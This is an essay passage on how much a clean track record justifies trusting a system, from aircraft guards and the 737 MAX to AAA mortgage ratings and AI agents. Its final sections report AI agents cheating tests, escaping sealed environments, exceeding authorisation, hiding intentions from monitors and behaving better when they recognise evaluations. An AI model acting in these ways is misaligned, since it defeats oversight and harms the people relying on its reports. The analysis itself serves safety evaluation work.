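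This works because the guard can measure the danger without machine learning and has a safe action to take. A guard for a self-driving car has both advantages to a lesser degree. It needs data on where pedestrians are, which usually has to come from another network. In March 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across the road. Its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software classified her in turn as a vehicle, as something else, as a bicycle and as unknown, and never correctly predicted her path. A guard that relied on the same software would have had the same faulty information.

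A simple emergency brake would avoid that problem, but it brakes abruptly, sometimes unnecessarily, and does not protect against a car coming from the side. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest combining several different kinds of guard, though they admit that nobody can verify that the guards would fail independently. Sometimes designers can make the task easier instead, for example by giving a driverless shuttle bus its own fenced track, where it has much less to detect.

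European regulators are preparing to certify some machine learning directly. In November 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) opened a three-month consultation on its first proposed rules. According to Unmanned Airspace, the rules cover AI that assists a person or works in a team with one, and leave generative AI for later. The agency aims for systems that are "both technically reliable and operationally understandable" (Bailey, 2025, *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*). A second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the framework to particular areas of aviation.

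EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the plan for these rules, bases them on the agency's earlier guidance. Under that guidance, applicants must define the conditions in which the system will operate and show that the training data represent those conditions. They must also show that the trained model performs well on data it has not seen, and that its users get explanations they can act on. If applicants cannot look far enough inside the model to satisfy the agency, they must add other protections, such as a monitor.

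These steps help the trials resemble later use, but the trials still fall short of three billion hours. The shortfall matters less while a pilot can notice a bad suggestion and ignore it, but it will matter more with what EASA calls advanced automation, where the person in charge may be somewhere else or absent altogether. EASA has begun to explore such uses in a further draft of its guidance.

### The story that comes with the part

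In *Search versus design* (2020), AI safety researcher Alex Flint points out that the FAA approves an aircraft based partly on tests and partly on the manufacturer's description of each subsystem and how it works. He thinks people come to trust any sophisticated artefact in this way.

According to Flint, designers build things in abstraction layers. An abstraction layer is a component with a simple, accurate description of how to use it, so the user can ignore its insides. Someone building a shed knows that a length of timber will bear the load and that she can saw it but not bend it. She doesn't need to know how the mill cut it. If she doubts the description, she can examine the smaller parts inside the component, which have their own descriptions. People can check a whole aircraft this way, layer by layer.

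Training works differently. Flint calls it search, because a computer tries many versions of an artefact and keeps whichever scores best. Most programs that could do a given job are too tangled to understand, so selecting only on score will almost certainly produce a tangled one. Nobody can then inspect it layer by layer, so testing is the only way to check it.

Flint illustrates this with the task of sorting whole numbers from smallest to largest, in a setting where one mistake would kill many people. This is about as favorable a task as a neural network could have. The right answer is never in doubt, a computer can generate unlimited examples, and the programmer knows exactly what the inputs can look like. Even if the network passed every test, Flint wouldn't use it, because a real list might be longer than any list in the tests and contain larger numbers. He would take the network apart,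 write down what each piece does, and check whether the pieces together form a correct method of sorting. A programmer can prove that an ordinary sorting program's method works on lists of any length.

Flint's claim that testing alone is appropriate only for simple artefacts seems too strong. AlphaFold2 is complex, and biologists reasonably rely on its tested predictions. Butler and Finelli's slow program could pass the necessary tests in 16 days however complicated it was. Simplicity matters less than whether testers can run enough trials that resemble later use. Complexity makes that resemblance harder to achieve, which may be what Flint has in mind.

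Rohin Shah disagreed with Flint. He would choose a network that had passed several million tests over a human to sort the lists, as long as the real lists were like the test lists. But he would prefer not to build a system in which one wrong output is catastrophic.

Flint replied that beating a human at sorting was a low bar. He agreed that a system should survive the failure of any one part, but thought this extremely hard because programs depend on thousands of small operations that everybody assumes will work. Shah answered that society uses human reliability as the bar for nuclear reactors and factories. People would ask for a different design if a system relied on a person to sort perfectly, and Shah argued that they should do the same if it relied on a network.

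Flint then dropped the claim that every output must be right and argued instead that some properties of an advanced AI system must hold at every moment. His example was that none of its actions ever pushes the Earth's temperature outside the range people can survive. If that was a poor example, he said, there must be a better one, perhaps a property of how the system chooses its actions. He argued that people have to look inside the system to be sure that such a property always holds.

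Shah agreed that a guarantee about a system's intentions would be very nice to have. He worried that its motives might change in some strange situation, or drift as the world became less like its training. He didn't think the danger was one output among millions suddenly being wrong, because a system doesn't reconsider all its goals before each small action. A human assistant's motives could change in these ways too, and he would still be pleased to have a well-meaning one. He accepted that AI systems should meet a higher standard than people if they are going to make more and more of the decisions.

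Aircraft designers do much of what Shah recommends. They add spares, voting systems and guards so that one wrong output won't bring the aircraft down. But the guards and the parts that count the votes have to work every time. Redesign makes the part that must never fail small enough for a few engineers to understand completely, so Flint's point still applies, but to a much smaller part of the system.

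Researchers may eventually find a way to be sure of a trained network without analyzing it layer by layer. ARC is trying to estimate from a network's weights how often it would fail disastrously, without having to observe such a failure in a sample. It still lacks several of the methods this would require.

### What pilots knew about MCAS

Layered understanding can also fail in an aircraft that engineers designed from parts. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish component failures from system failures, in which the parts work as specified but interact disastrously. They count the Boeing 737 MAX crashes among the worst recent system failures.

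The Boeing 737 MAX entered service in 2017 with bigger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward. In some steep manoeuvres the engines made the nose rise too easily, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down. Boeing also wanted pilots of the older 737 to be able to fly the new one without simulator training, which would have cost its customers money.

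Boeing's engineers first designed MCAS for rare high-speed manoeuvres. It acted only when two different kinds of measurement both indicated such a manoeuvre. In 2016 they extended it to lower speeds, let it move the tail about four times as far and removed one of the two measurements. MCAS then depended on a single vane on the side of the nose, which measured the angle of the oncoming air.

The hazard analysts had rated a malfunction of MCAS as less than catastrophic, so the rule against single points of failure did not apply. They assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within a few seconds. When Boeing tested this assumption in a simulator, the pilots had to deal only with the moving tail, without the false stall warning and conflicting airspeed readings that a broken vane would also cause.

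Some of the FAA officials who judged whether the aircraft was airworthy knew that MCAS had a wider role, but the separate group that decided how much training pilots needed did not. One of Boeing's technical pilots had asked this group to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and it agreed. In 2021 Boeing admitted to American prosecutors that two of its technical pilots had deceived the group, though a jury acquitted the only one who stood trial.

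The hazard analysis depended on pilots to catch a failure, but most of them did not know that MCAS existed. On 29 October 2018, a faulty vane on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta indicated that the nose was too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the crew pulled it back up more than twenty times before losing control. All 189 people on board died.

Boeing and the FAA then told pilots how to respond, and the fleet kept flying while Boeing worked on a repair. That December, FAA analysts estimated that without a repair the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. On 10 March 2019 a vane failed on an Ethiopian Airlines flight and 157 people died, bringing the total to 346. The fleet should have been grounded, even if, as Bishop's model implies, fleets generally become safer when they keep flying while engineers repair a fault.

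More flying before the first crash would have given little warning. Even a million clean hours could not have ruled out a rate of three catastrophic failures per million hours, 3,000 times the permitted rate. But between them, people already knew enough to prevent the crash. Some of Boeing's engineers knew that MCAS depended on one vane, and the analysts knew how quickly they were expecting pilots to react. Any airline pilot could have told them how confusing a cockpit becomes when several alarms go off together. Filan had said of laptops that somebody must also understand how the sub-systems combine, and nobody with the power to stop the MAX seems to have had that understanding of the plane.

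This was partly a failure of honesty, but it was also a failure of understanding. Certifiers can't inspect every part themselves, and the FAA had delegated much of the checking to Boeing's own employees, so its understanding of the MAX came largely from Boeing. In Flint's terms, pilots and some officials had received a story about the aircraft that was simple enough but not accurate, which was that it flew like the 737 they knew.

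The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020. MCAS now compares the readings from two vanes and does nothing if they disagree. It pushes the nose down only once each time the readings show the nose is too high, and never so hard that the pilots can't pull it back up. Pilots now learn about MCAS and train for its failure in a simulator.

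## Mortgage securities rated AAA before 2008

The FAA relied on Boeing's employees to do much of the checking of the 737 MAX. People who bought American mortgage securities in the early 2000s similarly relied on rating agencies, chiefly Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch. The sellers of the securities paid the agencies to judge how likely each security was to default.

By 15 September 2007, only 0.04 per cent of the mortgage securities to which S&P had initially given its top rating, AAA, had defaulted, according to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, a 2011 report by a Senate subcommittee. In a single day four months later, according to the same report, S&P downgraded or put on watch more than 6,300 mortgage securities and 1,900 securities built from such securities.

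### From house loans to AAA bonds

A lender made a loan to a household and sold it to a bank. The bank pooled thousands of such loans in a separate legal entity and sold bonds that entitled their holders to the households' payments.

The bank divided the bonds into slices called tranches. The lowest slice took the first losses when households stopped paying. The middle slice lost money only when the lowest was used up, and the senior slice only when the middle was used up. Investors in the lower slices earned more interest in return for the greater risk. In pools of subprime loans, which went to people with poor credit, the rating agencies typically rated between 80 and 95 per cent of the pool AAA.

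The middle slices, often rated BBB, were hard to sell. *The CDO Machine*, by the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, describes how banks bought middle slices from many different pools, combined them in a new pool and sliced that to create a collateralised debt obligation, or CDO. About 80 per cent of a typical CDO was rated AAA, although most of the slices in it had been rated much lower. The agencies accepted the banks' argument that if one slice went bad, the next was very unlikely to go bad at the same time. Some CDOs then bought slices of other CDOs.

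### Why investors didn't read the loan files

Suppose a CDO holds slices of 100 pools of 3,000 loans each. An investor who wanted to check it would have to consider 300,000 households. If he puts $10 million into the AAA slice because it pays 0.2 percentage points more than another AAA bond, he earns an extra $20,000 a year, which would not pay for one analyst. Even an investor willing to spend the money faced limits on analysis and computing power, which Hardie and MacKenzie examine in *The Lemon-Squeezing Problem*.

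Investors therefore compared bonds by their ratings and interest rates. *The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge* (MacKenzie, 2011), a study based on 87 interviews, describes how this made complicated securities easy to trade. A bank could look up the interest rate that other AAA securities were paying, and knew that its own would sell at the same rate. In one survey that MacKenzie cites, 74 per cent of American fund managers were required to observe a minimum rating. Regulators also let banks hold much less capital against highly rated securities, so a bank gained from a AAA rating whether or not it believed the rating was right.

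This had some justification, because insurers and other specialists had traditionally bought or guaranteed the riskier slices, and they studied the loans because they would lose money first. Buyers of the senior slice could rely on their caution. But CDO managers began to pay more for the middle slices than these specialists would, and soon bought nearly all of them. According to the commission, the managers mostly knew derivatives, not mortgages. One of them, Wing Chau, said he had relied on the rating agencies too, because "the rating stability was so solid".

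### A hundred loans

The CDO banks' argument depended on how likely loans were to default together. Take a pool of 100 loans, each with a 5 per cent chance of default, and suppose the senior slice loses money if more than 20 default. If the loans default independently, the chance of this is

Σ C(100, k) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, summed over k from 21 to 100,

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose which k loans default. It comes to about 2 in 100 million.

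Now suppose that one year in ten is bad, and 32 per cent of loans default in a bad year but only 2 per cent in any other. The average is still

0.1 × 0.32 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.05.

But in a bad year about 32 loans default, and the senior slice almost certainly loses money. This raises its overall chance of a loss to about 10 per cent, nearly five million times higher than before, though no single loan has become riskier.

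The senior slice pays in full every year until the first bad one, so until then its record looks the same under both models. In good years about two loans default instead of five, but an analyst who assumes independence will take this as a sign that the loans are safer than he thought. If he lowers his estimate of each loan's chance of default to 2 per cent, he will put the senior slice's chance of a loss at about one in a thousand trillion, which is even further from the truth than his earlier figure.

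More pools don't help him, because a bad year would hit them all at once. If 1,000 pools get through ten good years, he has ten clean trials rather than 10,000. Ten can't rule out a rate of one bad year in four, while 10,000 independent trials would rule out a failure rate above 0.03 per cent. He would need 29 good years in a row to rule out a rate of one in ten. The agencies had no such record for subprime loans, which had become common only in the 1990s, and they had little evidence of how any recent mortgages would perform if house prices stopped rising.

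Repackaging the middle slices made the mistake much worse. Suppose a defaulted loan pays back nothing, the lowest slice of each pool absorbs the first ten defaults, and the middle slice absorbs the next ten. If defaults are independent, a middle slice has about a 1 per cent chance of losing anything. A bank then buys the middle slices of 100 pools and combines them into a CDO whose senior slice loses money only if more than a fifth of the total is lost. If all defaults are independent, the chance of the senior slice losing anything is less than one in a billion billion.

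In a bad year, though, about 32 loans in each pool default, wiping out nearly every middle slice. The senior slice of the CDO then loses almost everything, while the senior slices of the original pools lose only about 12 of their 80 loans, or 15 per cent.

### The bad year

Many subprime loans charged a low interest rate for two years and a much higher one afterwards. Borrowers expected to refinance before the rate rose, which they could usually do if the house had gained value. When American house prices stopped rising in 2006, borrowers across the country lost this option at the same time. Someone who knew the loan terms could have seen that the loans all depended on rising prices, but this had never shown up in the record while prices were rising.

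The New York Times (2008) followed one security, GSAMP 2006-S5, which Goldman Sachs made from $338 million of second mortgages to riskier borrowers. On 17 August 2006, Moody's and S&P rated its safest slice, worth $165 million, AAA. Eight months later, Moody's warned that it might lower the rating. It cut the rating to the lowest investment grade in August 2007 and to junk in December.

Moody's rated 45,000 mortgage securities AAA between 2000 and 2007, including about 30 every working day in 2006, according to Phil Angelides, chairman of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, at the *Press Event on the Release of the Final Report* (2011). Only six American companies had the same rating. The securities that Moody's rated AAA in 2006 were worth $869 billion, and it later downgraded 83 per cent of them, according to the commission's figures in HuffPost's *FCIC Testimony*. In *The Credit Rating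 Crisis* (2009), Benmelech and Dlugosz counted 36,346 slices of all kinds that Moody's downgraded in 2007 and 2008, nearly a third of which had been AAA.

A downgraded security does not necessarily lose money, and the AAA slices of ordinary mortgage pools eventually lost only a few per cent of their value on average. The CDOs did far worse, as the example suggests. Investors lost an estimated $420 billion of the $641 billion they put into them, or about two-thirds. In October 2008 the International Monetary Fund estimated the financial system's total losses at $1.4 trillion, and MacKenzie points out that the largest category, $290 billion, was CDOs made from mortgage and similar securities.

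### Why the correction came so late

A bad mortgage security pays the same as a good one until enough households stop paying, so failures were not visible early, and they were not independent when they came. Even an outright mistake could go unnoticed for years. Fortune (2015) reported that Moody's had only recently discovered an error in its ratings of bonds going back to 2001. By then the error hardly mattered, because Moody's had already downgraded most of the bonds for other reasons.

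Some early CDOs mixed mortgages with loans on mobile homes, aircraft leases and mutual fund fees, and did badly in the early 2000s. Many in the industry drew the wrong lesson from this early warning. According to the commission, they decided that the variety had been the problem, because no manager could be an expert in both aircraft and mutual funds. They turned to residential mortgages, which seemed to have a stable record, and so gave up what diversification they had for assets that all depended on house prices.

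The rating agencies had little financial reason to be strict, because issuers paid for the ratings and could go to another agency if they disliked one agency's standards. Issuers of all kinds of debt paid nearly $5 billion for ratings in 2006, according to Brookings' *Credit Rating Agencies in the Crosshairs*. In August 2004, Moody's introduced a model that let banks sell more subprime bonds as AAA. About a week later, S&P moved to revise its own methods, and one of its executives urged colleagues to adjust the requirements for commercial property securities because of the "threat of losing deals".

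MacKenzie adds a cause that doesn't depend on greed. Each agency had one group for mortgage securities and another for CDOs. When CDOs made of mortgage securities appeared, the CDO group took the mortgage group's ratings as given and analysed the new CDOs much as if they were made of company debts. The CDO group thought a great deal about correlation, the tendency of debts to default together, but didn't specialise in mortgages, while the mortgage specialists, who knew the loans, used methods that didn't explicitly account for correlation.

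Mortgage specialists were also used to worrying more about early repayment than default. For decades government-backed bodies had guaranteed investors against defaults, so the main risk was that households would repay early when interest rates fell, leaving investors to reinvest at the lower rate. MacKenzie found that specialists kept worrying about early repayment even without the guarantees. Investors even judged subprime securities to be better than ordinary ones on this risk.

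Each layer had its experts, as the layers of a laptop do, but hardly anyone was responsible for how the layers combined. Banks could also profit from this, because having BBB slices rated a second time turned most of them into AAA bonds that sold for more.

### The people who read the loan data

A few investors did examine the securities. Michael Burry, a former doctor who ran a small fund in California, started reading their prospectuses in 2004. In the pools he followed, the share of interest-only loans rose from about 6 per cent in early 2004 to about 25 per cent by the late summer of 2005. The borrowers' average credit score hardly changed, so anyone who checked only the score would have missed the shift. From May 2005 he bought credit default swaps, contracts under which he paid a yearly premium and would receive a payout if a bond failed.

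His goal made it worthwhile to learn about the loans. Suppose a swap on a middle slice costs $2 a year for every $100 insured. If one year in ten wipes out the slice, the swap gains on average

0.1 × 100 − 2 = $8 a year.

Someone who believed that defaults were independent would expect a swap costing $2 a year to pay out less than $1.15 a year, so they would happily sell it. The buyer could gain fifty times the yearly premium, which made it worth spending months studying the loan terms. The owner of a AAA bond earned only an extra 0.2 per cent, too little to justify the same work.

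Other investors reached the same conclusion with less detailed analysis. John Paulson's fund, which made about $15 billion in 2007, relied partly on a chart of American house prices since 1975. His colleague Paolo Pellegrini made the chart and concluded that prices would have to fall by nearly 40 per cent to return to their trend.

Investors who won by betting against housing are famous, unlike those who bet too early, so the winners' success is weak evidence that reading the data usually worked. Saleuddin (2020) offers more systematic evidence. He took data on late payments and projected them forward with a method investors used at the time, which estimates how many borrowers who have missed one payment will miss the next. His forecasts closely fit the prices of the ABX, an index of subprime securities launched in January 2006. Investors could therefore have learned a good deal from the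 loan data about what the securities were worth once borrowers had begun to struggle, but it doesn't follow that an investor in 2004 could have used the data to predict when the trouble would start.

Being right early was also expensive. In the example, a swap buyer has a 73 per cent chance of going three years without a bad year, in which case he loses $6 for every $100 insured. His record then looks terrible, and the swap sellers look clever. Burry's investors lost patience in 2006, and he had to stop them from withdrawing their money.

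The bets also did little to correct the market at first. Before the ABX index, subprime risk had no public price that they could push down. Each swap also needed a seller, and banks bundled the sellers' side into new CDOs, so investors could lose money on the same mortgages several times over.

### Ignorance or incentives

One explanation is that almost nobody understood the danger. Gary Witt, a former managing director at Moody's, testified to the commission that the firm and nearly every other major participant "failed to grasp the magnitude of the housing bubble before 2007" (Witt 2010), though he had an interest in saying so. Better evidence comes from what people did with their own money. The economists Ing-Haw Cheng, Sahil Raina and Wei Xiong studied the personal home purchases and sales of 400 people who worked in mortgage securitisation. On average, these people had not sold before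 prices fell, and some had bought more property during the boom.

Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and UBS also lost heavily on CDOs they had arranged themselves, because they kept many of the supposedly safest slices. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that the banks had believed their models. The losses are weaker evidence of that belief than they seem, because the bankers who made the CDOs earned bonuses on the volume they sold, whatever later happened to the slices the bank kept. Their superiors might not have known enough to object. Citigroup's chief executive said that he would have taken no special notice of $40 billion in mortgage bonds with top ratings, according to the commission.

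The other diagnosis is that enough people understood the problems but had financial incentives to carry on. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* found that analysts at Moody's and S&P knew about lax lending, fraud and unsustainable house prices, and that the agencies had warned publicly of problems from 2003 while still issuing inflated ratings. Clayton Holdings, which checked samples of loan files for the banks, found in 2006 and early 2007 that 28 per cent of the loans fell short of the required standards, and the banks accepted 39 per cent of those anyway. Michalek, a former Moody's employee, wrote in *Statement of Richard Michalek* that the failures were unsurprising given the incentives that competent people faced. Benmelech and Dlugosz found that securities rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded, as one would expect if issuers had shopped around for the most favourable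 rating.

MacKenzie thinks it is very difficult to tell how much each cause mattered. The two also reinforced each other, because a firm that earns more by not looking for errors will sincerely stay ignorant of them. Witt also told the commission that in 2005 he didn't think the CDO ratings were wrong, but did think Moody's was spending far too little on getting them right.

Incentives seem to explain the ratings better than ignorance does. An honest analyst in 2005 might well have failed to predict the crash, but he only had to notice that he had no record of how subprime loans performed in a falling market, and refuse to rate securities backed by them as safe as the six strongest companies in America. Ignorance explains more about the banks, which probably wouldn't have kept so many of these securities if the people in charge had understood them. After the crisis, Congress told regulators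 to remove ratings from many of their rules, but issuers still pay for most ratings.

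## AI agents given real tasks

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to work through a task in many steps, with tools such as a web browser and without a person approving each step. Unlike a mortgage bond, which pays the same whether or not an analyst is studying it, an agent may behave differently when somebody is testing it. In that case, even a long clean record can mislead, and how much that matters depends on the job.

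### From letters to safety research

Suppose an office worker asks an agent to draft letters. A good draft saves her 20 pounds' worth of time, and a bad one wastes 5 pounds' worth before she throws it away. B is then 20 and L is 25 (the 20 she fails to save plus the 5 she wastes), so using the agent is worthwhile as long as fewer than 80 per cent of the drafts are bad. She will know within a week whether the agent meets that standard, because she reads each draft before it goes out, much as a biologist can check a predicted protein shape in a laboratory.

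The office worker can't spot an invented fact just by reading a letter. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for filing a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had made up. The decisions looked real, but anyone could have searched for them in a legal database in a few minutes. The office worker's record of good letters is evidence that the facts are reliable only if she has been looking them up.

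A programmer who asks an agent to change a website's code can test the change and restore the old version if it fails. If a good change saves her 50 pounds and a bad one costs her 200 to find and undo, B is 50 and L is 250, so fifteen clean changes are enough by the 3L/B rule. The rule doesn't work for a security hole that her tests don't cover, because the record stays clean until an intruder finds it. Restoring the old code also won't recall emails that the new code sent.

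If the agent writes the tests as well as the code, a misunderstanding of the task will probably appear in both. Agents also sometimes make a test pass without doing the work, for instance by writing code that gives the right answer only for the tested input. So the programmer should write some of the tests herself and keep them where the agent can't read them.

Now suppose a firm lets an agent work unsupervised on its network, where it reads email, moves files and logs in to other systems. Each task saves 10 pounds, and the worst failure is a breach that costs 10 million. The firm then needs

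n ≥ 3 × 10,000,000/10 = 3,000,000

clean runs. At 1,000 tasks a day this would take more than eight years, and models don't stay in use that long. OpenAI had planned to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model in October 2026, a month after GPT-6 Astra, and each new model needs a new record.

The developer of a model can collect runs much faster, with three million a day if 3,000 customers each run 1,000 daily tasks. But those runs aren't independent, because a message that misleads the model at one firm will probably mislead it at the others. Some breaches also stay hidden for months, so a day without a detected breach is weak evidence that no intruder got in. The other customers' networks may also differ from the firm's own.

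Reducing the loss from a breach is easier. If the agent can reach only files and accounts whose loss would cost the firm 10,000 pounds, 3,000 clean runs are enough, or three days' work. Bloomfield and Rushby's guard on an aircraft uses the same idea. This works only if the agent can't get past the restrictions, and in 2026 OpenAI's agents repeatedly got out of sealed test environments and into other organisations' systems. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* lists several cases, including one involving Australia's public health insurance system. A firm's estimate of L therefore has to include what the agent could do if the restrictions failed.

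The incidents also show that a trial can cause the very damage it is meant to reveal in advance. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that developers should train their most capable models without live internet access. This makes the trials safer but less like later use, because many customers want agents with internet access.

OpenAI's way of closing this gap resembles the farmer's trial on a corner of his field. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 2026) describes a model built to work alone for long periods. A small number of staff used it under monitoring, and it failed in ways that earlier tests had not caught. OpenAI withdrew it, wrote new tests based on the failures, improved the safeguards and gave some staff access again. The company concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do. Limited use is a sensible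 way to find what the tests miss, as long as the harm from the first failure is tolerable.

The fourth job is research meant to make later models safe. If an agent proposes a training method that seems to make models honest but actually teaches them to hide dishonesty, a developer may use it on the next model, which may then do the next round of research. Nobody can reliably estimate the harm this failure would do, and there may be no sign of it for years.

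Researchers can learn something about an agent from its track record on problems whose answers they already know. They can plant errors in a hundred old papers and count how many the agent finds, or build a model that misbehaves and see whether the agent's monitor catches it. But they can't collect a record of how safety methods work on models more capable than any yet built.

People may still be able to check research they could not have done themselves, just as they can follow a proof they could not have found. Suppose agents produce 1,000 results, 2 per cent of them are flawed, and reviewers catch all but two of the 20 flawed results. Those two are probably no worse than the others if the flaws are honest mistakes, but if the agent is working against its developers, they are the two it hid best. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) uses "scheming"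 to mean that a model secretly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Apollo, which tests models for scheming, is particularly concerned with models that undermine the methods for controlling themselves or their successors, because those are the methods this research is supposed to supply.

### The car that recognised the test

Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that could detect an official emissions test. In the laboratory test, a car's driven wheels turn on rollers while a driver follows a published schedule of speeds. The software checked, among other things, whether the distance travelled matched that schedule. If it did, the car controlled its exhaust emissions properly, but on the road it usually controlled them much less.

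In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University measured the emissions of three diesel cars on the road. They reported in May 2014 that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides, and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. A regulator could have run a thousand laboratory tests on these Volkswagens without finding anything wrong. The researchers didn't need to know anything about the software to find the problem.

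But the road measurements did not show what caused the emissions. Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year and recalled cars in the United States for a software update. Californian officials tested the updated cars and still found too much pollution. In September 2015 the company admitted that it had installed the cheating software deliberately. Independent researchers later worked out from the code how the cars recognised the test. In 2017 one group reported searching more than 900 versions of the engine software and finding a likely cheating mechanism in more than 400.

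Checking a car in this way is easier than checking an AI agent. Any ordinary drive exposed the fumes, but an agent may do something harmful only once in a million tasks. Engineers also wrote Volkswagen's code, so other engineers could read it. If a model learns during training to recognise tests, no programmer wrote the part that does it, and nobody may know where in the model to look.

### When a model recognises the test

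Evaluation awareness is an AI model's recognition that it is being tested. Apollo Research and OpenAI studied its effects in 2025 while trying to train models out of covert actions, such as hiding relevant information from the people they work for. They taught OpenAI's o3 model written rules against deception and trained it to reason about them before acting. In 26 evaluations covering more than 180 situations, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent.

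But o3 writes out its reasoning before it acts, and the researchers could see that it often suspected a test. When they changed this part of the reasoning, the model took fewer covert actions if the reasoning treated the situation as a test, and more if it did not. The researchers therefore could not rule out that recognising the tests explained some of the improvement.

The possible effect is large. Suppose a model recognises nine tests in ten and always behaves well in those, and that it misbehaves at a rate r when it doesn't recognise a test. If its overall rate in testing is 0.4 per cent, then

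0.1 × r = 0.004, so r = 0.04.

If a model recognised nine in ten tests and behaved well in all of those, a measured misbehaviour rate of 0.4 per cent would imply a rate of 4 per cent in real use, where there is no test to recognise. The nine in ten is an invented figure, and nobody knows the real share, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down.

Evaluation awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) put GPT-6 Astra through simulated security exercises before its release. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, the model completed an unauthorised attack on a simulated target in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In some runs it reasoned that an action was outside its permitted scope but did it anyway because it considered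 the action harmless. A model has some grounds for that belief if it knows the target isn't real. AISI acknowledged that awareness of the simulation might have affected the results, but still counted these runs as failures to follow instructions. That seems right, because a firm wants an agent to stay within its limits even when the agent thinks crossing them would do no harm, since the agent may be mistaken.

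A tester may also struggle to decide what counts as a success. METR, an American non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes in half its attempts. Its estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 depended on how it counted runs in which the model had cheated. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, solves 50 properly, passes 20 by cheating and fails 30. The tester must first notice the cheating. The success rate is then 50 per cent if he counts those 20 runs as failures, 70 per cent if he counts them as successes and 62.5 per cent if he leaves them out.

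Testers often notice that a model is cheating because they read its reasoning. OpenAI uses the term "monitorability" for how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is more monitorable than one that cheats without mentioning it. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than earlier models.

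That would be worrying even if Astra never misbehaved, because every other test provides weaker evidence when a model is harder to monitor. If a model stops writing that it suspects it is being tested, researchers can no longer tell whether it has become less suspicious or only less open about its suspicions. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek account of proposals by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, reports that the company has found monitoring gets harder as models become more capable. Altman and Brockman want the industry to agree on capability limits that a developer may exceed only after showing it has adequate safeguards. The criteria for passing the first limit would focus on monitorability.

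Developers can also accidentally make a model harder to monitor. If an automated grader can read a model's reasoning during training and penalises plans to cheat, the model may learn to cheat without writing down the plan. OpenAI's training guidelines therefore keep the reasoning hidden from automated graders, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The guidelines also recommend tracking how often models recognise tests and setting levels at which this would block further progress.

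### What the tests caught

Ordinary behavioural tests still work well enough to stop a release. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of problems found in its own tests. The model was better than GPT-6 Astra at finishing complex tasks but less honest about what it had and hadn't done. It also went beyond what the user had authorised without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

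OpenAI learned this without a theory of how the model worked. Whether or not the model recognised the tests, it failed them. Suppose a safe model passes a test 99 times in 100, while an unsafe one passes 90 times in 100 because it usually recognises the test. For an evaluator who starts out undecided, a pass raises the chance that the model is safe only from 50 to 52 per cent:

0.99/(0.99 + 0.90) ≈ 0.52.

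But a failure raises the chance that it is unsafe to 91 per cent:

0.10/(0.10 + 0.01) ≈ 0.91.

So a developer can have good reason to hold back a model that fails its tests, even if passing them would give little reason to rely on it.

GPT-6.1 Astra's faults were also the easiest kind to find by testing, because they appeared in fairly ordinary work. A fault that appears once in a million tasks, or only when the model estimates that a check is very unlikely, would be much harder to find.

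OpenAI still has to repair the fault. It wants agents to push through obstacles but not to go beyond what the user has allowed, and Jain told The Wall Street Journal that this balance is hard to achieve, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. The company plans to look for the cause and then train the same base model further, rewarding the right behaviour. If the new version passes the tests, it may have stopped overstepping, or it may have learned to recognise the situations where overstepping lowers its reward. More of the same tests won't show which, just as more laboratory tests could not have shown Californian officials whether Volkswagen's update had solved the problem. OpenAI would need evidence from real use or from inside the model.

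### Is a science of minds necessary?

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, thinks that good behaviour will not be enough evidence for trusting very capable systems. He argued in 2023 that AI researchers used to look for a theory of how minds work, whereas modern developers build networks that perform well without one. He expects such a network to end up caring about things that merely accompanied success in training. For example, natural selection favoured people who ate nourishing food, and it produced people who love ice cream. The network's behaviour will look right as long as those things keep accompanying success, so a record of its behaviour from that period wouldn't show that it cares about the wrong things.

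Critics of the evolution example argued that a person's learning during one lifetime may be a better guide to how networks learn than millions of years of selection, since people like ice cream because they eat it and enjoy it. But much of Soares's worry remains, because people also learn to want things that their parents and teachers never meant to teach them.

Another critic compared Soares's complaint to saying that aerodynamics stopped being a science once people started building planes. A defender replied that the builders of modern networks are closer to ancient cooks and physicians, who had recipes that worked but little ability to predict what would happen if they changed them, a description that fits the people who prepared manioc quite well. The objection that Soares asks for too much seems stronger, because it separates two of the farmer's goals. Knowing whether a network will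 stay honest in new conditions may require much less understanding than rebuilding it as an elegant program, which requires understanding all its workings.

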